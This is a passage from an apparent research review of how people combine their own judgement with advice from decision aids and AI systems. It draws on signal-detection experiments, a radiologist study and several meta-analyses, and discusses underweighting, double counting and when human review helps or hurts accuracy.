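Equal weights do almost as well as the best ones, so a person doesn't need to know exactly how much better the aid is. What she does need is to take account of how strong the evidence is on each side. A coin toss ignores this, and costs eight percentage points. (If the errors are independent, the person or the aid is right in 96% of cases. No rule based on this evidence can reach that figure, because strong evidence is sometimes misleading.)

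Settling disagreements by coin toss always gives the average of the two accuracies. In the table, this helps the person because the aid is more accurate than she is. If she were 84% accurate and the aid 77%, she would again score 81%, three points lower than she would alone. A poor rule for settling disagreements can therefore make someone less accurate than they would be alone, even without time pressure, provided the aid is less accurate than the person.

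### How far short of the best people fall

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with that of seven such rules. Participants had to say whether blue or orange dominated in images of dots in the two colours, mixed at about 52 to 48. A cover story presented the images as mineral samples and the aid as a chemical test. The aid had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time, and the researchers told participants so. Each participant completed 100 trials with the aid and 100 without it, and found out after each trial whether they had been right.

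Over three experiments with 108 people in the analysis, the aid raised accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. In terms of sensitivity, people gained 0.54 over their unaided d′. They remained 0.29 below the better of the two sources, which was usually the aid, and 1.00 below the best combination. They therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain, and on average would have done better by always following the aid. (The archived manuscript prints the formula for the best combination without the squares. For sensitivities of 1.5 and 2.0, that version would give 1.87, less than the aid alone.)

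Conditions for combining the two sources were unusually good. The researchers generated the aid's judgements from random numbers unconnected with the particular dots on the screen, so its errors were independent of the participants'. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People seem to have ignored this number, since they gained 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with it and 0.55 in the one without it.

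Difficulty finding the right weights cannot explain this, since equal weights would have brought people within about 0.08 of the best combination. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the number. The instructions may also have been too brief, as people were told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right.

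If the aid gives a person only its answer, she should require more evidence to contradict it than to agree with it. When this aid answers "orange", the odds are 93 to 7 that the sample is orange, so she should answer "blue" only if the image looks clearly blue to her. The average participant's cutoff between the two answers should have moved by 1.19 standard deviations, but it moved by 0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other. On this account, people used the aid sensibly but gave it about half as much influence as they should have.

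Another account fits the data equally well. Each person may have settled disagreements with the aid at random, with some people almost always deferring to it and others hardly ever. Bartlett and McCarley think this less plausible, because it would mean that people have no common tendency in how they treat an aid. Varying how clear the images are would help decide between the accounts. People who shift their cutoff should overrule the aid mainly when the image looks clear to them, while clarity should make no difference if people settle disagreements at random. People who overrule an aid at random waste much of what they know, so encouraging them to trust it a little more would solve only part of the problem.

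In a follow-up, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more reliable aids improved performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, reports that people came closer to the best possible performance as the aid became less reliable. This is because ignoring a nearly useless aid is almost the best anyone can do. Someone who is right 84% of the time would drop to 72% if they tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with an aid that is right 60% of the time. People close to the best possible performance must have given the poor aid less weight than that.

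Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* that changing how the aid presents its answer did not help. The same inefficiency also appears in tasks without coloured dots. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people compared faces with an aid, and their results were again closest to those of the least efficient rules. The paper notes similar results in visual search, target detection and numerical estimation.

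### Radiologists and an AI that see the same image

The best evidence on experts comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

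The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each finding, but it had no access to the clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The best combination of a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so there was some room to improve on the AI alone, but not much.

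The clinical history reduced radiologists' error by 4%. The AI's predictions did not reliably reduce it, although radiologists' answers moved about 18% closer to the predictions when they saw them. The radiologists also took 4% longer.

The average effect was near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists who saw its prediction did better than those who did not. When the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range, radiologists who saw it did worse. This loss supports Endsley and Selcon's claim that ambiguous advice lowers the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Selcon's own experiment did not cover the effect on quality. The difficulty of the images cannot explain the loss, because the researchers randomised whether a radiologist saw the prediction.

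Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because they sorted the cases by the radiologists' unaided readings. If a reading was confident and correct partly by luck, another reading of the same image is likely to be worse whatever the AI shows.

#### Underweighting and double counting

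To explain the losses, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists revise their probabilities:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds that the finding is present. Someone who combines the two sources perfectly has b and d both equal to 1. Radiologists gave the AI far less weight (estimated b = 0.26) than their own reading (estimated d = 0.88). AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8.

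But underweighting cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a person who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right probability. The best-fitting model therefore includes another mistake, which is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading.

This mistake can make a person change their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding is present in 20% of patients and the AI gives it a probability of 35%. On its own, 35% is evidence for the finding because it is above the 20% base rate. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow may already put the chance at 50%. If the finding were real, she would expect an AI that had analysed the same shadow to give a higher figure, so 35% may be a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's figure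 as independent evidence, she instead raises her estimate to about 55%, using the estimated b.

Agarwal and colleagues divided the readings by how the AI's evidence looks to someone who ignores this overlap. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| The AI's evidence, if one ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
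|---|---|---|
| looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, because the gains in a quarter of the readings almost exactly cancel the losses in the rest.

The model correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but not their size. In the largest group, it predicts that error rises by 0.001, while the data show a rise of 0.032. Some radiologists may have given the AI much more weight than the average suggests, at least in some cases, and the researchers did find that the weights varied between people. The sorting also uses the unaided readings, so luck may account for part of the pattern. This modelling was not in the plan the researchers registered before the experiment. The losses with uncertain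 predictions are therefore better established than the explanation for them.

The researchers then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist, or both should check each X-ray for cloudy areas in the lungs. If a missed diagnosis would do little harm, the AI should decide almost all cases alone. If it would do great harm, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own judgement correctly, they should see it in many more cases. These recommendations apply to the radiologists in this experiment and the algorithm they used, which dates from 2019. The experiment was not designed to show whether training or longer experience would teach radiologists to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement better.

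### Too little weight

People who give an aid too little weight usually lose only part of its benefit. For example, if the person with a d′ of 1.5 gives the evidence from the independent aid with a d′ of 2.0 a quarter of the optimal weight, she is right 85% of the time. That is four percentage points below the best combination and eight above what she achieves alone.

The evidence from language models is similar. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with an AI's help. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Bennouna estimates that the right level of trust would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so even severe underweighting can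 reduce accuracy only slightly.

Whether people give advice too little weight depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after seeing advice from a single source. They gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to either a personal AI or a human expert. If the adviser and forecaster are equally accurate and make independent errors, the right weight is 0.5, so 0.55 is slightly too high, but it is too low if the adviser is much more accurate.

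People may also be slow to learn how good an aid is. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) saw an AI succeed and fail, but revised their estimates of its accuracy only about half as far as they should have. This finding is about their general opinion of the AI, not the weight they gave it in a particular case. But people who start by underestimating or overestimating an AI will probably keep giving it too little or too much weight for longer than necessary.

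### Too much weight

The recent experiments offer less direct evidence of overweighting, partly because they report averages. If most people underweight an aid and a few follow it blindly, the average shows underweighting. The clearest evidence still comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the advice was bad, like those with the flight planner and the icing displays. Villavicencio and colleagues' finding also suggests overweighting, since shading words made people agree more often with a language model that was wrong half the time.

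People can also give an aid too much weight in a less obvious way, by ignoring the correlation between its answer and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person who takes an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both rely on the same evidence, and so counts the shared evidence twice. This mistake does no harm if their evidence doesn't overlap.

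We can use the formulas above to work out when double counting does harm. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2.0, the aid has a d′ of 1.5, and ρ is 0.75. The aid then adds no information to her own judgement. If she combines the two as if they were independent, her d′ falls to 1.91 and her accuracy drops slightly, from 84% unaided to 83%. She will also be much too confident, because she believes the combination has a d′ of 2.5. This overconfidence matters when she needs to be nearly certain before she acts.

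Bennouna points out that distrust can offset double counting. If ρ is 0.5 in the same example, the person should give the aid's evidence, relative to her own, only about half the weight it would deserve if the two sources were independent. Someone who distrusts the aid by that amount weights the evidence correctly by accident, and would do worse if a trainer persuaded her to trust it more.

When the aid is more sensitive than the person using it, overlap between the two is a reason for the person to rely more on the aid relative to their own reading, and distrusting it makes their decisions worse. Most of the radiologists were in this position, because the AI was more accurate than they were.

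### Weight in the wrong cases

A person can give an aid the right weight on average and still use it badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 in half of her cases and 0.5 in the other half, and that the aid's values are reversed. Each of them alone is right about 75% of the time. If she gives their evidence equal weight in every case, she is right about 86% of the time. If she adjusts the weights to the type of case, she is right about 90% of the time. General advice to trust the aid more or less would not produce that improvement.

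People seem to be poor at adjusting how much weight they give a system's advice from case to case. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when their insight is worth less. Giving the algorithm the same weight in every case would produce this pattern. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received advice on every case responded to it only weakly, and often failed to identify the cases in which it would have helped most.

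Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how people adjusted their estimates in each case after seeing an AI's prediction. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then saw the AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half of them knew how accurate the AI was.

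People moved furthest when the AI contradicted an estimate close to 0% or 100%. They moved less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a confident estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, implies a different pattern. If an AI is right 80% of the time and classifies a person as over 21, someone who had estimated a 50% chance of that should move 30 points, to 80%. Someone who had estimated 5% should move only about 12 points, to 17%. Relative to this rule, participants therefore gave the AI the most influence when it contradicted the estimates they had claimed to be surest of.

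People also made too little use of the AI's answer when it agreed with them. On average, they stopped responding to "over 21" once their own estimate that the customer was over 21 exceeded 62%. If the AI is again right 80% of the time, someone whose own estimate is 62% should move to 87%. Staying at 62% doesn't change which answer is likelier, but a bouncer who has to be 80% sure before he lets someone in would turn away a customer he should admit.

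The same patterns appeared whether the AI was right or wrong. That alone does not show bad judgement, because participants had only the photograph to go on, and their first estimate already reflected what they saw in it. Large shifts away from extreme estimates may also be more reasonable than they seem. If people who give a 5% chance that someone is over 21 are wrong a quarter of the time, they are overconfident and should give way when the AI contradicts them. Testing this would require comparing each person's first estimates with how often the people in those photographs were over 21.

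## Results pooled across many experiments

A single experiment can show that an aid helped or harmed people at one task, but not how common either result is. To estimate that, researchers use meta-analysis, which statistically averages the results of many experiments. The meta-analyses on decision aids compare aided people with unaided people, with the aid alone, or with whichever of the two did better. None calculates how well the best possible combination of a person's judgement and the aid's advice would perform, which would require data on how strongly the evidence supported each answer.

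### How reliable an aid has to be

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for the level of reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. Diagnostic automation, such as a collision alarm, tells a person what state the world is in. They took 35 data points from 20 studies of systems that were sometimes wrong. Each point paired a system's reliability with how much better or worse people performed with it than without it. A straight line through these points crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%, so below that level people tended to do worse with the aid. Reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload.

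*Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a later paper that cites this work, puts the threshold at about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. (The two figures are equivalent for an unbiased aid if both states are equally common, since Φ(1.35/2) is 75%.) According to the same paper, people who use an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would unaided, but worse than the aid alone. They rely less on a worse aid, but may still rely on it when ignoring it would be better.

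This supports the claim that advice can lower performance below the unaided baseline, but only for unreliable aids. The exact threshold is doubtful, because it should depend on how accurate the person is without the aid. If people settled disagreements with the aid by tossing a coin, an aid that is right 70% of the time would raise one person's accuracy from 60% to 65% but lower another's from 90% to 80%. The crossover near 70% may mostly reflect how well the participants in those 20 studies did on their own.

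Reliability is also hard to define when the event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are heading for a conflict. It catches nine of the ten and raises 30 false alarms. It classifies 96.9% of the pairs correctly, far above the threshold, but only nine of its 39 alarms (23%) are real. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the pairs correctly.

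The US Federal Aviation Administration carried out a meta-analysis to find out whether there was a valid standard for the accuracy of its Conflict Probe, which predicts conflicts for air traffic controllers. It noted that the probe's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

A poor aid does not have to do harm, because people can largely ignore it, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants seem to have done with their least reliable aid. But those participants had no other task, and a busy operator may not have time to judge which alarms to ignore.

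### More automation and better routine performance

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to examine what happens as a computer takes over more of a task. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. In their scheme, a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or extends to a later one. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

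Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment instead and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It is +1 if every increase in automation went with a better result, −1 if every increase went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no trend. Tau therefore measures how consistent a trend is, but not how large the gain was.

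| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Performance on a secondary task while it works | 8 | +.29 | .04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |

Performance with working automation rose in twelve of the sixteen experiments, showed no trend in three, and fell in one. The loss after a breakdown is consistent with the results of the navigation and telerobot experiments, but it is less certain than the gain. A two-tailed test, which does not assume the direction in advance, would give p = .06.

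The researchers report a p-value of .056 for workload, which they round to .05. But their test statistic, t = −1.28 with twelve experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of .11. They seem to have halved the p-value an extra time, so the evidence that automation reduces workload is weak. By contrast, in Endsley and Kaber's box game, workload rose strongly with the level of automation (tau = +.80).

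The results for situation awareness were also mixed. It fell in five experiments, showed no trend in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. Onnasch and colleagues measured it by people's answers to questions about the situation, but also counted following wrong advice as a loss of awareness.

#### What this means for the claim about advice

The routine results count against a general claim that aids harm performance. If the extra work of considering advice usually outweighed the benefit, people should do worse with a working aid, but the pooled experiments mostly show the opposite. Even in the game with the boxes, the overall trend was positive (tau = +.64) despite the dip from joint planning.

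At the highest degrees of automation the computer decides alone, and performance may improve there because the person no longer takes part, so a rising trend does not prove that advice helps. Six experiments are more relevant because in them the automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. These come closest to the comparison that Endsley and Selcon left to future research. Their average tau for routine performance was +.68, which means that while the aid was working, help with choosing an action generally gave better results than information alone.

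Onnasch and colleagues use the same six experiments to warn about that step. They report an average tau of −.90 for performance after a breakdown, and conclude that people are much more vulnerable once the computer helps to choose actions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −.82 and −1. Both experiments came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis, so the warning needs independent confirmation.

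A more important limit is that "routine" performance leaves out wrong advice. The pooled analysis counts Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment as a perfect gain from automation (tau = +1). Pilots who received wrong commands did worse than pilots with no aid, but this result does not enter any of the averages. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in command-and-control decisions. All their aids improved performance when the advice was right, but wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than those of an unaided group, especially if the aid had recommended one specific option. The analysis again records only the gain.

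In one of the pooled experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which valves could leak or stick and sensors could fail. Some students had no aid. Others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student agreed. Students with an aid performed better on both the main and secondary tasks than those without one. Only students who had used the most automated aid had difficulty returning to manual control.

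However, the tendency to rely on the aid without enough checking did not depend on how much the aid did. An aid that only gives a diagnosis can also mislead people, so Endsley and Selcon's alternative of supporting situation awareness is less safe than it sounds. In two earlier experiments with similar aids, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of these participants had not checked all the information needed to verify it.

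### Gaining from an AI and still falling short of it

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large synthesis for AI systems, compared people who had an AI with people alone and with the AI alone. It drew on experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report a numerical measure of performance for the person, the AI and the two together, along with the number of participants and the spread of their results. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 separate effects because many had several conditions or measures.

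To compare different measures, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between participants, with a small correction for sample size. People with an AI did better than people alone, with g = +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the AI alone, g was +0.30, but the interval included zero.

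It may seem odd that aided people were level with the AI or slightly ahead of it, yet behind the better of the two. The figures become clearer when one separates the experiments by who did better alone:

| Aided people compared with | AI better alone (249 effects) | Person better alone (121 effects) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.54 | +0.46 |

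The average difference from the AI alone combines moderate losses where the AI was strong with very large gains where it was weak. The +0.40 is the figure most relevant to the claim that advice lowers performance. Even when the AI was worse than the people using it, they did better on average with it than without it.

Comparing the combination with the better of two measured averages also makes it look slightly worse than it is, because the higher average is partly due to luck. If 50 people working alone, an AI and the combination all truly performed equally well, the combination would look about 0.06 standard deviations worse on average, which is too little to explain the results.

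#### How both can be true

Suppose a person alone scores H, a better AI scores A, and the person with the AI ends up a share w of the way from H to A. Then

gain over the person alone = w × (A − H)

shortfall from the AI alone = (1 − w) × (A − H)

Any w between 0 and 1 produces both a gain and a shortfall. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% accuracy when they used an AI, which was 73% accurate by itself. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left it four points below the AI's.

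The same researchers also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time, and with the AI they were right 90% of the time, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would also explain the pattern across the pooled experiments. However, the experiments did not assign people to be better or worse than the AI, so tasks where people had the advantage may differ in other ways. For example, people might find it easier to spot an AI's mistake in a picture of a bird than in a hotel review.

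#### How common a loss is

The average gain was +0.64, but the effects varied widely. The estimated variance between them was 0.40, which is a standard deviation of 0.63. If the true effects are normally distributed with this mean and spread, people would do worse with the AI than without it in about 15% of cases.

When the comparison is with the better of the operator alone and the system alone, the same calculation, with a variance of 1.19, puts about 42% of effects above zero. That is fairly close to the observed share among decision tasks that the researchers scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effects (44%) were positive. Operators with an aid therefore usually do better than operators without one, and it is not rare for them to do better than both the unaided operator and the system alone.

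#### Decisions and creation

Vaccaro and colleagues also separated decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, from creation tasks, which had open-ended answers. People working with a system did worse than the better of the person or the system alone in decision tasks (g = −0.27, 336 effects), but did better in creation tasks (g = +0.19, 34 effects). The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant (p = .006).

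This contrast is less useful for cockpits and control rooms than it looks. Choosing one of three targets is a decision task, but drawing a route around storms, as the pilots did, is closer to an open-ended one. People working with AI improved on people alone by similar amounts in both kinds of task, +0.65 for decisions and +0.52 for creation. The contrast therefore has more to do with the AI's ability than with the effort of considering advice. Few AIs before mid-2023 could write or draw better than a person, so people could more easily add something to the AI's work.

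### Whether newer systems change the picture

Language models now do many creation tasks well, so the older average may no longer apply. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used a set of AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, and these are the results from October 2026 beside the earlier ones:

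| | AI in general, 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects compared with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Effects compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average g | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Average g without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Neither the shortfall nor the gain over people alone has clearly changed with generative AI so far. The shortfall looks larger for generative AI, but the difference of 0.12 is only about one standard error, and without the outliers the shortfall is smaller for generative AI.

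The formula above gives a reason to expect the shortfall to grow, because if A rises while H and w stay the same, both the gain and the shortfall increase. The shortfall would shrink only if people relied more on the AI as it improved, or learned to recognise its errors. The pooled data may be too old to show this, because *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and researchers usually need many months to publish an experiment. Its average probably reflects models well behind those of late 2026.

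The average shortfall also depends on few experiments, because only 54 of the 451 tested the AI alone. The other 88% show that people did better with a language model, but not whether the model would have done better still without them. Experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest, since researchers have more reason to include that condition when they suspect the AI is stronger.

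The agents may also have made errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI from a different company checked 30 more. The second AI agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for that, but with a sample that small, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the results are similar to those of the earlier review, for which people extracted the numbers.

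### Clinicians who use language models

There is much less pooled evidence for clinicians. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Yet *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that met its criteria for comparing clinicians with and without a language model.

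Two of the ten studies could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Two studies with broader scores for diagnosis and treatment showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1), but for a new setting Wang and colleagues predict a result between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Three studies found no overall difference in time taken. Models improved clinical documents, but between 26% and 36% of outputs contained factual errors.

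Some studies of this kind cannot separate the model's help from practice. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 110 cases of rare disease without the model. Two weeks later they diagnosed the same cases with the model's reasoning and suggestions. Some may have remembered difficult cases or thought about them in between, and any resulting improvement would count as a benefit of the model. Half of the clinicians would have had to repeat the cases without the model to rule this out.

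In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference tools, either with or without GPT-4. The control group, which did not have GPT-4, had a median score of 74%. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the median was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

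The model outscored the unaided physicians by 18 percentage points, the same gap as in the experiment with hotel reviews. With the model's help, the people judging reviews gained 14 points, but the physicians gained only two. The physicians may have trusted their own diagnoses too much. Some of the shortfall may also come from not knowing how to use GPT-4, because the physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers wrote the prompts for the model alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is no guide to current systems.

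#### Should the physician step aside?

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew a strong conclusion from results like these in an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who correct it will usually make care worse. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which clinicians with an AI did not outperform the AI alone. (Two of the four have financial interests: Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.)

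Their claim is a forecast about the average performance of the aid alone, and it does not imply that physicians decide less well with an AI than without one. The studies in their essay mostly used simulated patients, and several compared a model only with physicians working alone. In one, OpenAI's o3 listed the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. This result shows a large A − H, but not what the internists would have done with o3's answer.

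An AI working alone can also have higher average accuracy even when human review prevents dangerous errors. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and makes a dangerous error in 1% (these numbers are invented). With a physician checking it, accuracy falls to 93%, but dangerous errors fall to 0.2%. A meta-analysis of accuracy would count this as a loss, although most patients would choose the physician's check. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and recommend measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does. Physicians could also add dangerous errors if they overruled the AI mostly when it was right.

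### What the averages leave out

The pooled experiments cover tasks that researchers could conveniently test. A typical task has a known right answer, a clear score and an AI that is wrong often enough for its errors to be worth studying. Real systems may handle routine cases for months before an unusual one makes them fail, and an average over laboratory cases does not show how people would handle that case. If every wrong choice counts equally, the average also gives a route that adds eight minutes of flying time the same weight as one that passes between two growing thunderstorms.

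Speed adds a similar problem. Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues convert completion times to the same scale as accuracy and quality. A person who reaches a worse decision in much less time can produce one positive and one negative effect, and the average does not show that the decision was faster but worse.

Many participants were also novices. Fourteen of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation used students. In the 2024 review, 164 of the 370 effects came from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Experts and non-experts in that review gained similar amounts over the unaided baseline (+0.67 and +0.63). For generative AI, crowdworkers gained less than other participants. So there is little sign that using novices has made aids look better than they are, though neither review measured the effects of using the same system for years.

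Pooling also obscures whether the person had information the aid lacked. In many experiments, both work from the same picture or text, so there is less to gain from combining their judgements. This can explain why people with a good aid do no better than the aid alone, but not why they do worse, since they could match it by always following its advice.

Two people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do, according to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*. A colleague can explain what she saw and how sure she is, which may be easier to use than the number an aid displays.

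Publication bias affects the two main comparisons differently. Researchers who want to show that an AI helps people may leave a disappointing result unpublished, and a small experiment is easier to abandon than a large one. In the 2024 review, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, with an estimated slope of 1.96 per unit of standard error. If this slope holds throughout, an experiment with about 22 people per group would show a gain about 0.4 larger than one with 200 per group. The 2026 review found the same tendency. Neither review found clear evidence of it in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

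The true gain over the unaided baseline is therefore probably smaller than +0.64 or +0.53. The effects in small experiments may also have really been larger, for example because supervision was closer or participants were better trained, so the slope is not a reliable correction. A statistical method that adds experiments presumed missing added none in 2026. Still, the large experiment with 227 radiologists found an average benefit close to zero, which is less than the average from many small experiments would have suggested.

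## Designs meant to prevent the loss

Decision aids help on average, but some experiments found losses when people spent time comparing two plans, were swayed by poor suggestions, or misjudged how much weight to give advice. Engineers have tried to prevent these losses by changing what the computer shows, when it shows it, and which cases it is used for. The most important test is to compare these designs with an ordinary recommendation on cases where the computer is wrong, but researchers have seldom done this.

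### Drawing the danger instead of a route

Endsley and Selcon designed a display to help pilots find their own route around enemy aircraft, instead of proposing a safe route as a conventional decision aid would. It drew each enemy aircraft's launch success zone, the area in which its missiles could reach the pilot, so the pilot no longer had to estimate how far the zone extended.

*Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment* reports a test of the zones with twelve experienced Royal Air Force pilots. They flew a simulated low-level approach to a target at 450 knots, and three enemy aircraft appeared for about 30 seconds. The pilots had to avoid these aircraft while staying as close as possible to the planned path. Each pilot flew eight trials with the zones and eight without them, when the display showed only a symbol for each enemy aircraft, with its type and speed.

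The pilots spent an average of 6.5 seconds inside the zones when they could see them and 11.75 seconds when they could not (p < .001). They strayed no further from the planned path when the zones were visible.

The test favoured the display, which drew the edges of the zones, because the researchers scored pilots by their time inside them. In combat, the display helps only if the computer puts those edges in the right place. The computer calculated each zone from the enemy's type, speed, position and angle. If it misidentified a fighter as one with shorter-range missiles, it would draw the zone too small, and a pilot could fly confidently along the edge while still within range.

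Endsley and Selcon also froze the simulation in half of the trials and tested what the pilots knew:

| What the question was about | Pilots' answers with the zones | p |
|---|---|---|
| Their own heading | better | .026 |
| Their own roll | better | .10 |
| How imminent the threats were | better | .07 |
| Whether an enemy could launch at them | no reliable difference | – |
| Which threat had the highest priority | no reliable difference | – |
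| Where the enemy aircraft were | worse | .08 |
| Which aircraft would be a threat if they kept their course | worse | .06 |

Only the heading result is significant by the usual standard. But five of the thirteen measures had p-values of about .10 or lower, and chance alone would produce one or two. So the zones probably did change what pilots knew, even if no single result in the table is reliable.

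Endsley and Selcon suspect that the zones distracted pilots from the aircraft symbols, and that pilots who could see the present danger made fewer predictions of their own. They compare this to complacency about automation. If they are right, even a display that recommends nothing can replace part of the pilot's own thinking. This would matter if the display failed, but it may not matter while the display works, since a pilot who stays outside the zones is safe without knowing exactly where each enemy is.

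The pilots rated their own understanding higher with the zones, but these ratings were correlated with their confidence and not with the accuracy of their answers. The display may therefore have made some pilots more confident without making them better informed, the combination Endsley and Selcon consider most dangerous.

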